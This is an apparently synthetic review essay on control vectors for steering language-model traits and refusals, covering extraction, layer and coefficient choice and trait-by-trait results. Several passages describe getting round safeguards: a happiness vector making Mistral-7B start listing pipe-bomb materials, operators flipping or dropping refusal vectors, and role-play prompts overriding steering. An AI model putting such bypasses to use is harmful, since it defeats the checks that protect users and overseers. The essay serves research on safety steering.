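# Control vectors as a way to give language models stable traits and reliable refusals

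## What control vectors are and what is being asked of them

A control vector is a list of numbers added to a language model's internal calculations while it runs, to push its behaviour towards, for example, cheerfulness, honesty or declining dangerous requests. Some researchers call it a steering vector and call the practice steering. A vector takes few resources to make and leaves the model itself unchanged, and users can turn it up, down or off. Because of these properties, people hope to use vectors not only to change a model's tone but also to give it lasting character traits and, in particular, to make it refuse unsafe requests reliably.

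### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how the model processes each one. The model turns the token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. One part of each layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, another part works on the current token alone, and both update the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token using these probabilities, then runs that token through the same layers to produce the next.

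The numbers in that running list are the model's activations. In GPT-2-XL, an early model that steering researchers have often used, the list has 1,600 entries for each token. Activations depend on the text and change with every token. The weights are a far larger set of numbers, learned in training, that determine what each layer does to the list, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, changes the weights. Developers use it, among other things, to teach a model to refuse requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. The model generates a refusal token by token, as it does any other answer, and has no separate switch that enforces it.

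A control vector is a fixed list of numbers that the software running a model adds to the model's activations at one or more layers, usually at every token. The model's weights don't change. The software first multiplies the vector by a coefficient that sets its strength, and a negative coefficient pushes the activations in the opposite direction. Researchers typically get the vector by running the model on contrasting texts, such as honest and dishonest ones, and taking the difference between the activations.

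Theia Vogel shows the effect in a 2024 tutorial, *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, on vgel.me. Vogel made an honesty vector for Mistral-7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, and asked the model what it would tell its boss if it was late for work after partying the night before. With a coefficient of −0.3, the answer was a slightly sanitised but essentially true story. At −1.5 it included a made-up work event, and at −2 it included a claim that the sky was green. Pushing towards honesty also failed at +3, where the answer became a loop about a global pandemic. The coefficient gives finer control than rewording a prompt, but only over a limited range, beyond which the text becomes incoherent.

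### The assumption that concepts are directions

A list of 1,600 numbers can be treated as a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and adding a vector moves the point in some direction. Steering towards honesty therefore relies on "more honest" being roughly the same direction in that space whatever the text is about. The general form of this idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. An early hint came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models assign to words, where the difference between "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between "man" and "woman".

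*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. Some models represent the days of the week in a circle, and others represent the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral. Many published cases support the weak form, including sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning and refusal. But the weak form is so weak that hardly any finding could refute it, so it offers little assurance that the next trait somebody wants to steer will be a direction.

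The survey describes a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers looked for a direction that separated white stones from black, but reached only 62–75% accuracy. When they looked for "my stones" against "your stones" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. The model did represent the stones linearly, but by owner rather than colour. This ought to worry anyone who works on traits, because honesty is much harder to define than the colour of a stone. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset, so success with one vector in one model is weak evidence about another. Consistent with this, Braun (2026) reports in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering works on average, but the size of the effect varies from input to input,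 and steering is unreliable for many behaviours.

### What would make it a trait

A disposition concerns what something would do, so a glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Personality psychologists also expect a trait to be fairly stable over time and to show up across situations. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, adopt the psychologist Gordon Allport's point that the behaviours a trait produces need not look alike. An agreeable person may comfort a friend in one situation and accept a compromise in another, and the two acts serve the same function even though they share almost no words. By this standard, a vector that merely makes a model produce more honest-sounding phrases has not given it a trait.

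A steered tendency counts as a dispositional trait, then, to the extent that it passes four tests:

1. Does it show across varied inputs and tasks, including ones unlike the texts behind the vector?
2. Does it last through a long conversation?
3. Does it survive further training of the model?
4. Does it appear in what the model does, as well as in what it says?

Zhang and colleagues offer a usable design for testing breadth. For each of five personality traits, they collected 500 pairs of opposite reactions to the same situation and searched the model for internal features that distinguished the two. They then reworded the pairs to check that the features tracked meaning rather than vocabulary. After that check, they steered the model with those features on a separate set of situations and on a benchmark of social abilities. They measured both how often the steered model chose the option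 typical of the trait and how many of its responses remained valid. The second measure matters because steering too strongly can make most answers incoherent, while the few that remain coherent give a high trait score.

*EigenBench* (2025) crossed five unsteered models with five persona prompts, including a utilitarian, a Taoist and a corporate one, and scored the combinations for value alignment. The persona prompt accounted for 79% of the variance and the model for 21%. So models have some dispositions that persist across prompts, but a change of instructions can easily have a larger effect.

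Personas weaken over long conversations, and questionnaires miss this. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, prompted seven models to play people with different levels of ADHD symptoms and followed 1,370 conversations for 18 turns each. The models' self-descriptions stayed stable, but outside ratings of how strongly the persona came across tended to fall. A control vector might hold up better than a prompt because the software can add it at every token, while a prompt gets further back as the conversation grows, but this hypothesis still needs testing.

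Fine-tuning can unintentionally change a model's character. Beckmann and Butlin describe the best-known case, in which researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure computer code and it began to express anti-human views and give deceptive advice on unrelated subjects. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change this way. If narrow training can produce a broad bad trait, it can presumably weaken a good one. A vector made for the old weights also may not work on the new ones.

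The best documented of these problems is the mismatch between how a model describes itself and how it behaves. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models personality questionnaires and then tasks that psychologists use to observe behaviour. In the sycophancy test, a model answered a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma with a user's contrary opinion attached, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. Only about 24% of the associations between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that research on humans predicts, compared with 50% expected by chance, though the largest Qwen model did clearly better than chance. Prompting a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness (a coefficient of 3.95) but had no significant effect on its sycophancy (0.03).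 This experiment, too, used prompts rather than vectors, but anyone who judges a steered model by asking it about its personality could be misled in the same way.

The conduct test can be hard to apply to honesty. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a truthful model, which avoids false statements, from an honest one, which asserts what it takes to be true. A wrong answer may therefore reflect ignorance rather than dishonesty. Vogel asked Mistral-7B whether a person who wanted to know how to avoid going to prison had honest intentions. The model answered yes with the honesty vector added and no with it subtracted. Vogel had built the vector from prompts about acting honestly, yet it changed the model's judgment of someone else's honesty. Vogel doesn't settle why, but the vector may represent the concept of honesty more than a tendency to act honestly.

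### Whose trait it is

If a steered model passes all four tests, does the trait belong to the model alone or to the model and the vector together?

A steered model resembles an example from philosophy. The entry *Dispositions* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dead electrical wire attached to a device, the "electro-fink", which senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live before contact. On the simplest analysis of dispositions, which considers only what would happen if you touched the wire, it is live, because current would flow. Most people want to say that the wire is dead and has a gadget attached. David Lewis's view supports them, since he held that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature must have the same dispositions, and a duplicate of this wire without the gadget is dead. By the same reasoning, a steered model never acquired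 the trait, because an identical copy of its weights, run without the vector, behaves as it always did.

Jennifer McKitrick disagrees with Lewis's general principle and argues that some dispositions depend on surroundings. A town, for example, can stop being vulnerable when someone builds a wall around it, even though the town itself hasn't changed. The encyclopedia entry supports her position. On this view, just as the town is really safe while the wall stands, a steered model can have a real disposition to refuse while the steering is applied.

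Steering a model toward a trait can also overlap with training the trait in. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a simple form of fine-tuning can learn to add a constant vector to the activations on every pass. If that vector lies along a trait's direction, fine-tuning and steering are the same calculation. They also note that a model can shift from one persona to another within a single conversation, so stable traits may belong to a persona more than to the model as a whole.

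When judging reliability, it seems best to attribute a steered trait to the model and the intervention together. Every copy of a model includes the traits stored in its weights, but someone has to keep applying a separate vector, even though the arithmetic may be identical in both cases.

### From activation addition to Calcagni's proposal

The method took its present shape in 2023. Earlier researchers had run a separate optimisation to find each steering vector. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed that they could make one by running the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracting one set of activations from the other. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of the completions mentioned weddings or something related, compared with about 2% without it.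 That October, Zou and colleagues extended the approach to honesty, power-seeking, emotion and harmlessness, and used the same directions both to read a model's state and to control it. They also noted that a fixed vector pushes the same way regardless of the input, which is still a drawback of the plain method. Vogel's tutorial, which Willison (2024) recommended to his readers in February 2024, came with a software package that cut the time needed to make a vector to about a minute.

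Gianluca Calcagni, an IT consultant with a degree in mathematics, took the next step in a 2024 essay called "Control Vectors as Dispositional Traits". If vectors can shift a model's honesty or its willingness to refuse, he reasoned, then developers could choose a whole character for a model they do not plan to retrain. He lists twelve traits in four groups:

- "Anti-Optimizer Balances" keep the model within the limits people set for it. The Remissive trait, for example, has it halt at once on request and stay halted until someone tells it to resume.
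- "Core Beliefs" concern seeing the world as it is. The Truthful trait has the model check its own reasoning for fallacies and biases.
- "Communication Styles" aim at clarity without manipulation. A model with the Forthright trait lists its assumptions and, when in doubt, confirms that the other person has understood.
- "Work Ethos" covers how it goes about a task. The Scrupulous trait has it look for ambiguities in its instructions and ask about them instead of guessing.

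Calcagni deliberately leaves refusal off the list because he expects refusing and ethical traits to clash in hard cases. One of his twelve traits, Dependable, even requires that the model never refuse a task. Anyone who wants steering for safe refusals is adopting his framework but dropping part of its content.

His reasons for hope are mostly practical. Fine-tuning is slow and expensive and can introduce subtle biases, while control vectors seem to work with many kinds of model. He suspects that more capable models will have more traits to steer. He also thinks a model is less likely to go rogue while it plays a well-behaved role, though he concedes that the role is forced on it. To check what a vector has captured, he proposes making another vector for feigned honesty and comparing the two.

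Calcagni writes that the effect is probabilistic, with unknown margins of error. Nobody can guarantee that a vector works in every context or that several vectors combine properly, and the steered model may still be vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round its safeguards. Even full control over some aspects of behaviour could leave a model's aims at odds with ours. He says the method in its current form "is not true AI safety", though it might give people working on true safety more time. The essay reports no experiments, and most of its traits concern conduct over long stretches of work, where the studies of prompted personas found the most problems. In August 2025 he added a note welcoming *Persona vectors*, in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic identified directions for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. He did not expect those to suffice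 for safety either.

### When nobody is in charge

Calcagni says in passing that only developers can use control vectors, because the method requires access to a model's internal states. That is true of a model kept on a company's own servers, where the company controls the weights and activations and the public sees only text.

A decentralised model is run, and sometimes trained, by many independent parties with no single one in charge. Each party may hold a full copy, or they may share the work between their machines. An operator, meaning anyone who runs the model on their own hardware, can have the access that Calcagni reserved for developers. They can apply a refusal vector faithfully, but they can also leave it out, flip its sign, or fine-tune the weights until it no longer works, and the other parties may have no way of knowing. Vogel's tutorial includes a small demonstration of the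 danger. With a system prompt to refuse unsafe instructions, Mistral-7B declined to explain how to make a pipe bomb. When a fairly weak happiness vector was added, it began to list the materials.

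## How a control vector is extracted and applied

Turner and colleagues made a vector from one pair of words. Most researchers now average over dozens or thousands of contrasting texts, because the two texts in any pair differ in many ways besides the trait, and averaging cancels much of the accidental difference. They then choose where in the model to add the vector, to which tokens, and how strongly.

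### From contrasting prompts to a vector

Suppose a developer wants an honesty vector. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, follow what has become the usual procedure:

1. Write two sets of prompts, one that brings the trait out and one that suppresses it.
2. Have the model answer all of them.
3. Have a second language model judge the answers, and discard any that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour.
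4. Run each remaining prompt and answer through the model and record the activations at one layer.
5. Average the activations over the tokens of each answer, then over all the answers in each set.
6. Subtract the average for the suppressing set from the average for the other.

If $\bar h(x)$ is the average activation over the tokens of answer $x$, and $D_+$ and $D_-$ are the two sets of answers, the control vector is

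$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+}\bar h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-}\bar h(x)$$

Researchers call this the difference of means, and each layer has its own. A model told to lie sometimes tells the truth anyway, and without the filtering in step 3, that answer would count towards the wrong average.

A control vector can only be as specific as the contrast between the prompts used to extract it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 training scenarios for honesty. In each one, the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) describes a mistake the model made earlier, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user then asks about it. The honest and dishonest versions of the system prompt differ only in a closing instruction to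 report truthfully or to deflect. When making a psychedelic vector on vgel.me, Vogel chose "sober from psychedelic drugs" as the opposite persona because plain "sober" would have brought alcohol into the vector.

Language models can write much of the text used to extract a control vector. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reuses the recipe from *Persona vectors*, which combines five pairs of opposed system prompts with 20 questions to give 200 answers per trait. *PERSONA* (2026) generates the prompts, questions and scoring rubrics automatically, and its vectors still worked well when a small open model wrote the prompts. In *VSPO* (2026), a small model drafts answers and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewrites each draft in two opposite directions. The rewritten pairs are closely matched, but the small model might never have produced that text. Herbster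 and colleagues avoid this problem by using only answers from the model they want to steer.

Another common design makes a matched pair by appending each of two possible answers to the same question. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, object that activations at an answer token may be distributed differently from those in the prompt. They instead sort prompts by whether the model shows the behaviour on its own, and record activations at the last prompt token. Their pairs are less closely matched, but the contrast comes from the model's own behaviour.

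Researchers have not agreed on how many examples to use. Herbster and colleagues use 50 scenarios, while *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) uses 5,000 texts showing a high level of each personality trait and 5,000 showing a low level.

### Other ways to find the direction

Vogel's tutorial uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. If $d_i$ is the difference between the activations for the positive and negative halves of pair $i$, and $\bar d$ is the average difference, the first principal component is

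$$v = \arg\max_{\|u\|=1}\sum_i \big(u\cdot(d_i-\bar d)\big)^2$$

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) points out a weakness in this method. If every honest activation equaled its dishonest partner plus exactly the same vector, that vector would be perfect for steering, but the formula would have no answer because the differences wouldn't vary. *EasySteer* (2025), a steering software framework, includes a variant that measures both halves of each pair from their midpoint. Each pair then contributes half its difference and the opposite of that, so the analysis recovers the right line in Im and Li's ideal case. Both versions find a line but don't determine which end is honest, so the software has to check which class lies further along it and flip the sign if necessary.

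Im and Li prove that, of all single vectors, the difference of means turns negative activations into their positive partners with the smallest average squared error. This follows because the average of a set of points always has the smallest mean squared distance to them. But the proof concerns distances between activations and doesn't guarantee anything about behaviour, so they also compared the methods on seven behaviours in a small Llama chat model, using questions with two possible answers. The difference of means did best on all seven. With its refusal vector, for example, the model chose the refusing answer 90% of the time, compared with 80% for a vector from a classifier and 64% for one from principal components.

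The classifier in that comparison is usually logistic regression. It learns a weight for each entry of the activations, plus a constant $b$, so that

$$P(\text{honest}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

comes out high for honest examples and low for dishonest ones. The weights $w$, scaled to length 1, give the steering direction $\hat v$. Herbster and colleagues multiply $\hat v$ by the gap between the two class averages along it, so that a coefficient of 1 moves a token by exactly one gap. Im and Li scaled theirs by a standard deviation instead, and in their illustrative example the vector came out much too short, which may explain part of its poor showing.

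The choice between logistic regression and the difference of means often matters little. Herbster and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the directions the two methods produce, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity averaged 0.99 for compassion and 0.94 for honesty in Llama-3.3-70B, but only 0.80 for honesty in Qwen3.6-27B, where honest and dishonest activations overlapped more. The researchers suspect that logistic regression is the better choice when activations overlap like this. Unlike the difference of means, it also supplies the boundary between classes that selective steering requires.

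A developer can also optimise a vector directly. They freeze the model's weights, add a trial vector $v$ during a run, and measure a loss $L(v)$, such as how improbable the desired answer is. Then they adjust the vector slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, and repeat:

$$v \leftarrow v-\epsilon\,\nabla_v L(v)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small step size. This takes more computation than averaging, but it can work from very little data. Herbster and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Jacob Dunefsky and Arman Cohan, who found that vectors optimised on a single misaligned example generalise broadly. The loss can be almost anything. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) trains a vector to make AI-written text easier to detect. That freedom is also a risk for anyone who wants a trait, because the optimisation rewards whatever makes the target text likely, and this may not be the trait the developer had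 in mind.

### Adding the vector to every token, or only to some

Under fixed addition, the plain method, a coefficient of $\alpha$ turns the activations $h$ of every token into

$$h' = h+\alpha v$$

"Every token" can mean all tokens, including the prompt, or only those the model generates, and the choice can have a large effect. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt telling it to be dishonest, which cut its honesty score from 93 to 24 out of 100. Adding the honesty vector to all tokens raised the score to 75, compared with 38 when it was added only to the answer. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from changing how the model processes the instruction to lie.

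To avoid pushing every token alike, the drawback that Zou and colleagues noted, projection-aware steering first checks where the token lies. Its projection, $\rho = h\cdot\hat v$, says how far along the steering direction the token is. The classifier's boundary lies at $m=-b/\|w\|$, the point where both classes are equally likely. A token with $\rho$ of at least $m$ passes through unchanged. For the rest, Herbster and colleagues offer two corrections. One sends the token to a target projection $s$:

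$$h' = h+(s-\rho)\,\hat v \qquad \text{if } \rho<m$$

The target is the positive class's average projection plus $\alpha$ times its standard deviation. The other correction mirrors the token across the boundary:

$$h' = h+2\alpha(m-\rho)\,\hat v \qquad \text{if } \rho<m$$

With $\alpha=1$, the token ends up as far beyond the boundary as it was short of it.

The difference is easy to see in a model with only two activations per token. If the honest examples average (3, 1) and the dishonest ones average (1, 1), subtracting the second average from the first gives the vector (2, 0), so $\hat v$ is (1, 0) and a token's projection is its first activation. The boundary is halfway between the classes, at 2, and the target is the honest average, 3, which is the case $\alpha=0$. The other two methods use a coefficient of 1.

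| Token before steering | Fixed addition | Sent to target 3 | Mirrored across boundary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | (2.5, 2) | (3, 2) | (3.5, 2) |
| (1.9, 2) | (3.9, 2) | (3, 2) | (2.1, 2) |
| (2.4, 2) | (4.4, 2) | (2.4, 2) | (2.4, 2) |

The token at (2.4, 2) was already on the honest side. Fixed addition pushes it well past the honest average, while the other two methods don't move it. Those two differ most on the token at (1.9, 2), which is just short of the honest side. The target method moves its first number to 3, while mirroring barely changes it. All three methods leave the second number unchanged because the steering direction doesn't involve it.

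Settings used in practice push tokens that fail the test much harder. For honesty in Llama-3.3-70B, the best mirroring coefficient was 4, which would move the token at (0.5, 2) to (12.5, 2). The best target lay 36 standard deviations beyond the honest average. The standard deviation is computed from averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens do, so this distance is less extreme than it sounds, though the push is still large.

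In Herbster and colleagues' tests, mirroring preserved the models' general abilities best and fixed addition preserved them worst. But selective steering leaves ordinary text unchanged only if that text falls on the right side of the boundary. For honesty in Llama, tokens from neutral prompts lay around or below the boundary, so the method steered many tokens that needed no correction.

### Choosing the layer

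The best layer to steer is usually somewhere in the middle of the model, though this is only a rough guide. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) searched four small models for the best layer for each of seven behaviours. The best layers were all between 11 and 16 in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, which have 32 layers each, and between 17 and 19 in Qwen2.5, which has 28. The best layer varied more in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), which uses a different kind of vector. For refusal, it was layer 20 in a Qwen model, 10 in a Llama model and 8 in a Mistral model. A developer therefore can't safely copy a layer number from one model to another. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) point out in *TopoSteer* that steering at a badly chosen layer can be worse than not steering at all.

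The obvious way to choose a layer is to test them. Raj adds and subtracts each vector at every layer, finds the layer with the largest difference in behaviour, and then tests it and its neighbours at coefficients from −2 to 2. Raj chooses the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions. This is sensible for a general-purpose vector that should both increase and decrease a behaviour, but someone who only wants more refusals has no obvious reason to care how well the layer reduces them.

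Other researchers choose layers without having to steer the model first. Vogels and colleagues use each layer's vector to classify the examples it came from, and steer at every layer where it does so accurately enough. Nguyen and colleagues argue that such tests of separation don't measure what matters. They treat the difference within each pair as a point and score a layer by the length of the shortest network of lines that connects all the points.

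Bhandari and colleagues give the model a tiny push at each layer and measure how much the next-token probabilities change. They use this to choose one layer for each trait and a second for each prompt, because prompts differ in which layer responds most. The trait's layer gets 80% of the weight. Since a large response may not be in the intended direction, they separately check whether a positive push produces text with more of the trait. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier trained to predict the best layer for each input. For most purposes, a search over layers seems good enough. Herbster and colleagues found that this search can focus on the middle layers and use a small test set, because the differences between layers are large.

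### Choosing the coefficient, and why too much ruins the text

In the earlier model with two activations, a coefficient of 100 moves the token at (0.5, 2) to (200.5, 2) and the token at (2.4, 2) to (202.4, 2). Language models repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size. Rescaled to length 1, both tokens are about (1, 0.01), so almost all of the difference between them is lost.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that as the coefficient grows, the probabilities for the next token stop depending on the prompt and approach values set by the vector alone. With a coefficient of 200, the most likely next tokens for a joy vector included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", whatever the prompt was about. Mistral-7B failed in a similar way with Vogel's psychedelic vector. Its pitch for a television show began with "a kaleidoscope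 of colors" and ended in a long string of the letter o.

The damage starts well before that point. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a simplified model that had learned its training data perfectly, and measured its cross-entropy, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. For small coefficients, steering raises cross-entropy by an amount proportional to $\alpha^2$. Even a small coefficient therefore does some damage, but halving it cuts the damage to about a quarter. The researchers also found that as the coefficient rises, most tokens become more likely, then peak and become less likely. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones. Between these peaks is a useful range where the concept is prominent but a handful of words don't yet dominate the output. Experiments on eleven real language models broadly matched these predictions, but the location of the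 peak varies by prompt, so no single coefficient is always ideal.

Vogels and colleagues respond by choosing a new coefficient for each token. They attribute ruined text to strong pushes that move activations outside the range the model normally produces. To prevent this, they draw a boundary around 95% of the activations from prompts that show the desired behaviour. For each token, they use the largest coefficient that keeps the steered activation inside the boundary. If the steering direction never enters that region, they stop at the point closest to it. Averaged over seven datasets, this steered better than fixed coefficients of 1 and 1.5 in all six models they tried.

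Most developers use a single coefficient, chosen to give the strongest effect that keeps quality above a minimum. Herbster and colleagues require the steered model to keep at least 90% of the unsteered model's coherence, meaning how fluent and well organised a judge model finds the text. Bhandari and colleagues require an average fluency of at least 3.5 out of 5. A coefficient chosen for one layer or model doesn't transfer to another, because vectors and activations differ in size between them. To make strengths easier to compare, Raj also reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activations at that layer.

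To limit lost ability, Raj requires that accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and common sense fall by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, and that the data rule out a larger fall with reasonable confidence. After fixing each setting, Raj tested it on new questions. The average effect on behaviour hardly changed (0.125 when the settings were chosen, 0.124 on the new questions), but the limits on lost ability were harder to meet. With the 1-point limit, no steering was possible for 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, and only 9 of the other 24 passed both the behaviour and ability tests. With the 3-point limit, 40 of 55 passed.

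Even a setting that passes such a test may produce bad text. Izawa and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, one of Raj's three benchmarks, usually moved by less than half a percent even when steering had made the model's writing incoherent. Picking an answer from a list is evidently much easier than writing a paragraph. At the 3-point limit, Raj's models also lost about 10 percentage points on average on a set of maths problems that had not been used to choose the coefficient, although the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases.

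The measure of behaviour can mislead in the same way. Raj chose the settings using questions with two possible answers, then had the models write freely and asked a judge to score refusal from 0 to 4. Subtracting the refusal vector lowered the average score from 2.62 without steering to 2.25, as intended. Adding the vector should have raised the score, but it also lowered it, to 2.51. Anyone tuning a refusal vector should therefore use freely written answers.

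### Steering through a few attention heads

By the middle of a model, the running list of activations holds the combined output of all earlier layers, including facts, grammar and the topic of conversation. Izawa and colleagues suspect that this is why steering harms coherence. A difference of means taken there includes some unrelated material along with the trait, and a large coefficient amplifies both. They tried to add the vector where the trait first appears instead.

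The attention part of each layer consists of several heads, which work separately and add their results to the list. Izawa and colleagues extracted vectors for six personas, among them evil, sycophantic and humorous ones, before and after each part of each layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the persona's direction changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply at the attention part of layer 20, and stayed stable afterwards. In Llama-3.1-8B the turn came at layer 14. They then computed a separate difference of means $v_i$ for the output of each head in that layer. These add up to the vector for the whole attention part, $v_{\text{attn}}$, so each head's contribution is

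$$s_i = v_i\cdot v_{\text{attn}}$$

Three heads stood out in each model, and they were the same three for all six personas.

To check that these heads mattered, the researchers prompted Qwen2.5-7B to adopt a persona and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero, first the three in layer 20, then others in two more layers. The persona weakened sharply, while coherence and MMLU scores held steady. Zeroing random heads had no such effect.

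Izawa and colleagues then compared steering through the three heads with steering at other places, including the running list. For each place, they measured how much of a persona they could add, or remove from a model prompted to show it, while keeping coherence at 80 out of 100 or higher. Adding and removing six personas gave 12 comparisons per model. Steering through the three heads worked best in 11 of them for Qwen and 9 for Llama. In Llama's other three, which amplified evil, sycophancy and hallucination, adding the vector to the running list just after attention worked better. They take this as a sign that harmful answers depend on more than style.

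In two larger models, Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, several layers contained such heads, so a developer would have more places to find and steer. Izawa and colleagues call them "Style Modulation Heads" because they mainly affect style and have little effect on facts or on following instructions. That helps explain why steering through them does so little damage, but it also makes them a doubtful place to control refusal, since controlling refusal should change what the model is willing to do. Refusal was not among the six personas, so it is unknown whether it has a similar set of heads.

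## Which traits respond to steering, and how evenly

Even at a well-chosen layer and coefficient, some behaviours respond to steering far better than others. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 of them on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. They sorted the behaviours into five categories:

- personality traits, meaning the "Big Five" that psychologists most often use (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism)
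- misalignment behaviours, such as deception and sycophancy
- persona archetypes, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate
- public figures, such as Marie Curie
- style and format, such as writing in capitals

They computed each vector as a difference of means at layer 15, following the method in *Persona vectors*. For comparison, they told the unsteered model in the prompt whom to play. GPT-4.1 then scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, on a scale from 0 to 100, and separately scored the answer's relevance and coherence.

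| Category | Trait score with steering | Trait score with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering did about as well as prompting in the top two rows and much worse in the bottom two. Results for style and format were mixed. Steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for capital letters.

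Steering also made answers much worse. Average relevance was 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting, and average coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. Steered models often ignored the user's question and talked about the trait instead. These averages cover all 50 behaviours, so the personality answers may have suffered less than the rest. Still, Herbster and colleagues require a steered model to keep 90% of its coherence, so they would have rejected most settings that did this much damage.

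The damage also explains why raising the coefficient strengthens a trait only up to a point. Bas and Novak tried coefficients from 1 to 20. The trait score rose, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found the same curve across 150 concepts and 1.4 million steered answers from three small models. They labelled each answer as understeered (the concept is missing), successful, or oversteered (the answer no longer addresses the prompt coherently). As the coefficient rises, the understeered share steadily falls and the oversteered share steadily grows. The successful share is what remains, so it rises and then falls. The range of coefficients that works is wide for some concepts and almost nonexistent for others.

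More training examples seem to widen the range of steering coefficients that work. With Bas and Novak's vegan persona, vectors made from few examples peaked at low coefficients, while those made from many kept improving at higher ones.

### Does steering shift dispositions but not supply knowledge?

Bas and Novak think the table shows a division between dispositions and knowledge. On their account, the model already has some tendency towards neuroticism, which a vector can increase, but playing Marie Curie requires facts about her life and work, which a vector does not make the model recall. Steering towards Marie Curie or a doctor scored 40 to 60 points below prompting.

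A plausible explanation is that a prompt puts the name "Marie Curie" into the text, where the model can attend to it at every later token and use what it associates with the name, whereas a fixed vector adds the same numbers at every token.

The evidence for the table's ranking of categories is weaker than it looks, because the order changed when Bas and Novak searched over coefficients. In that search, personas and style cues reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and declined sooner. Public figures came last both times. The gap between personality and personas may therefore depend partly on which coefficients were averaged.

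Formatting is another problem for the theory, because a lack of biographical knowledge can't explain why steering a model to write in capitals often fails. Fan and colleagues divided their concepts into surface formatting, discourse habits such as asking a clarifying question, and broader personas and topics. With difference-of-means vectors, the success rates were 9–12% for formatting, 21–30% for discourse habits and 20–27% for personas and topics, depending on the model. These rates are low partly because they include results from coefficients that were too weak or too strong, but formatting still did worst in all three models.

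Bas and Novak also did not test knowledge directly. They scored how strongly the persona came across, at one layer of one model. A better test would be to ask the steered model questions about Curie's life and count the correct answers. For now, steering seems to work badly for public figures, while for broad attitudes it can work as well as a prompt, though with some loss of quality.

The misalignment results matter most for safety. Steering raised the hallucination score by more than 60 points over prompting, so anyone with access to a model's activations can easily make it less reliable. This may not be as easy in every model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) audits open-weight models using vectors for 53 traits. In its case study of "evil", behaviours that were ordinary persona directions in one model acted as safety-sensitive policies in another. The standard contrast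 between prompts was not enough to recover those policies, perhaps because a model that refuses to play an evil character writes no evil answers to average.

### Big Five steering outside the questionnaire

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) got much weaker results on the Big Five than the 90.8 score for personality suggests, despite using a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model fill in a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, then used linear regression to find the direction in the activations that best predicted each trait score.

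In one test of the extraversion vector, the model chose the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half of them extraverted and half introverted. As the coefficient rose, its choices moved from introverted to extraverted. When a description of an extraverted character was added to the prompt, steering had no observable effect at any coefficient. Steering also had little effect when the model wrote freely about a difficult decision or answered a dissatisfied customer. If character descriptions could override refusal vectors as easily, a role-play jailbreak would be enough to bypass those vectors.

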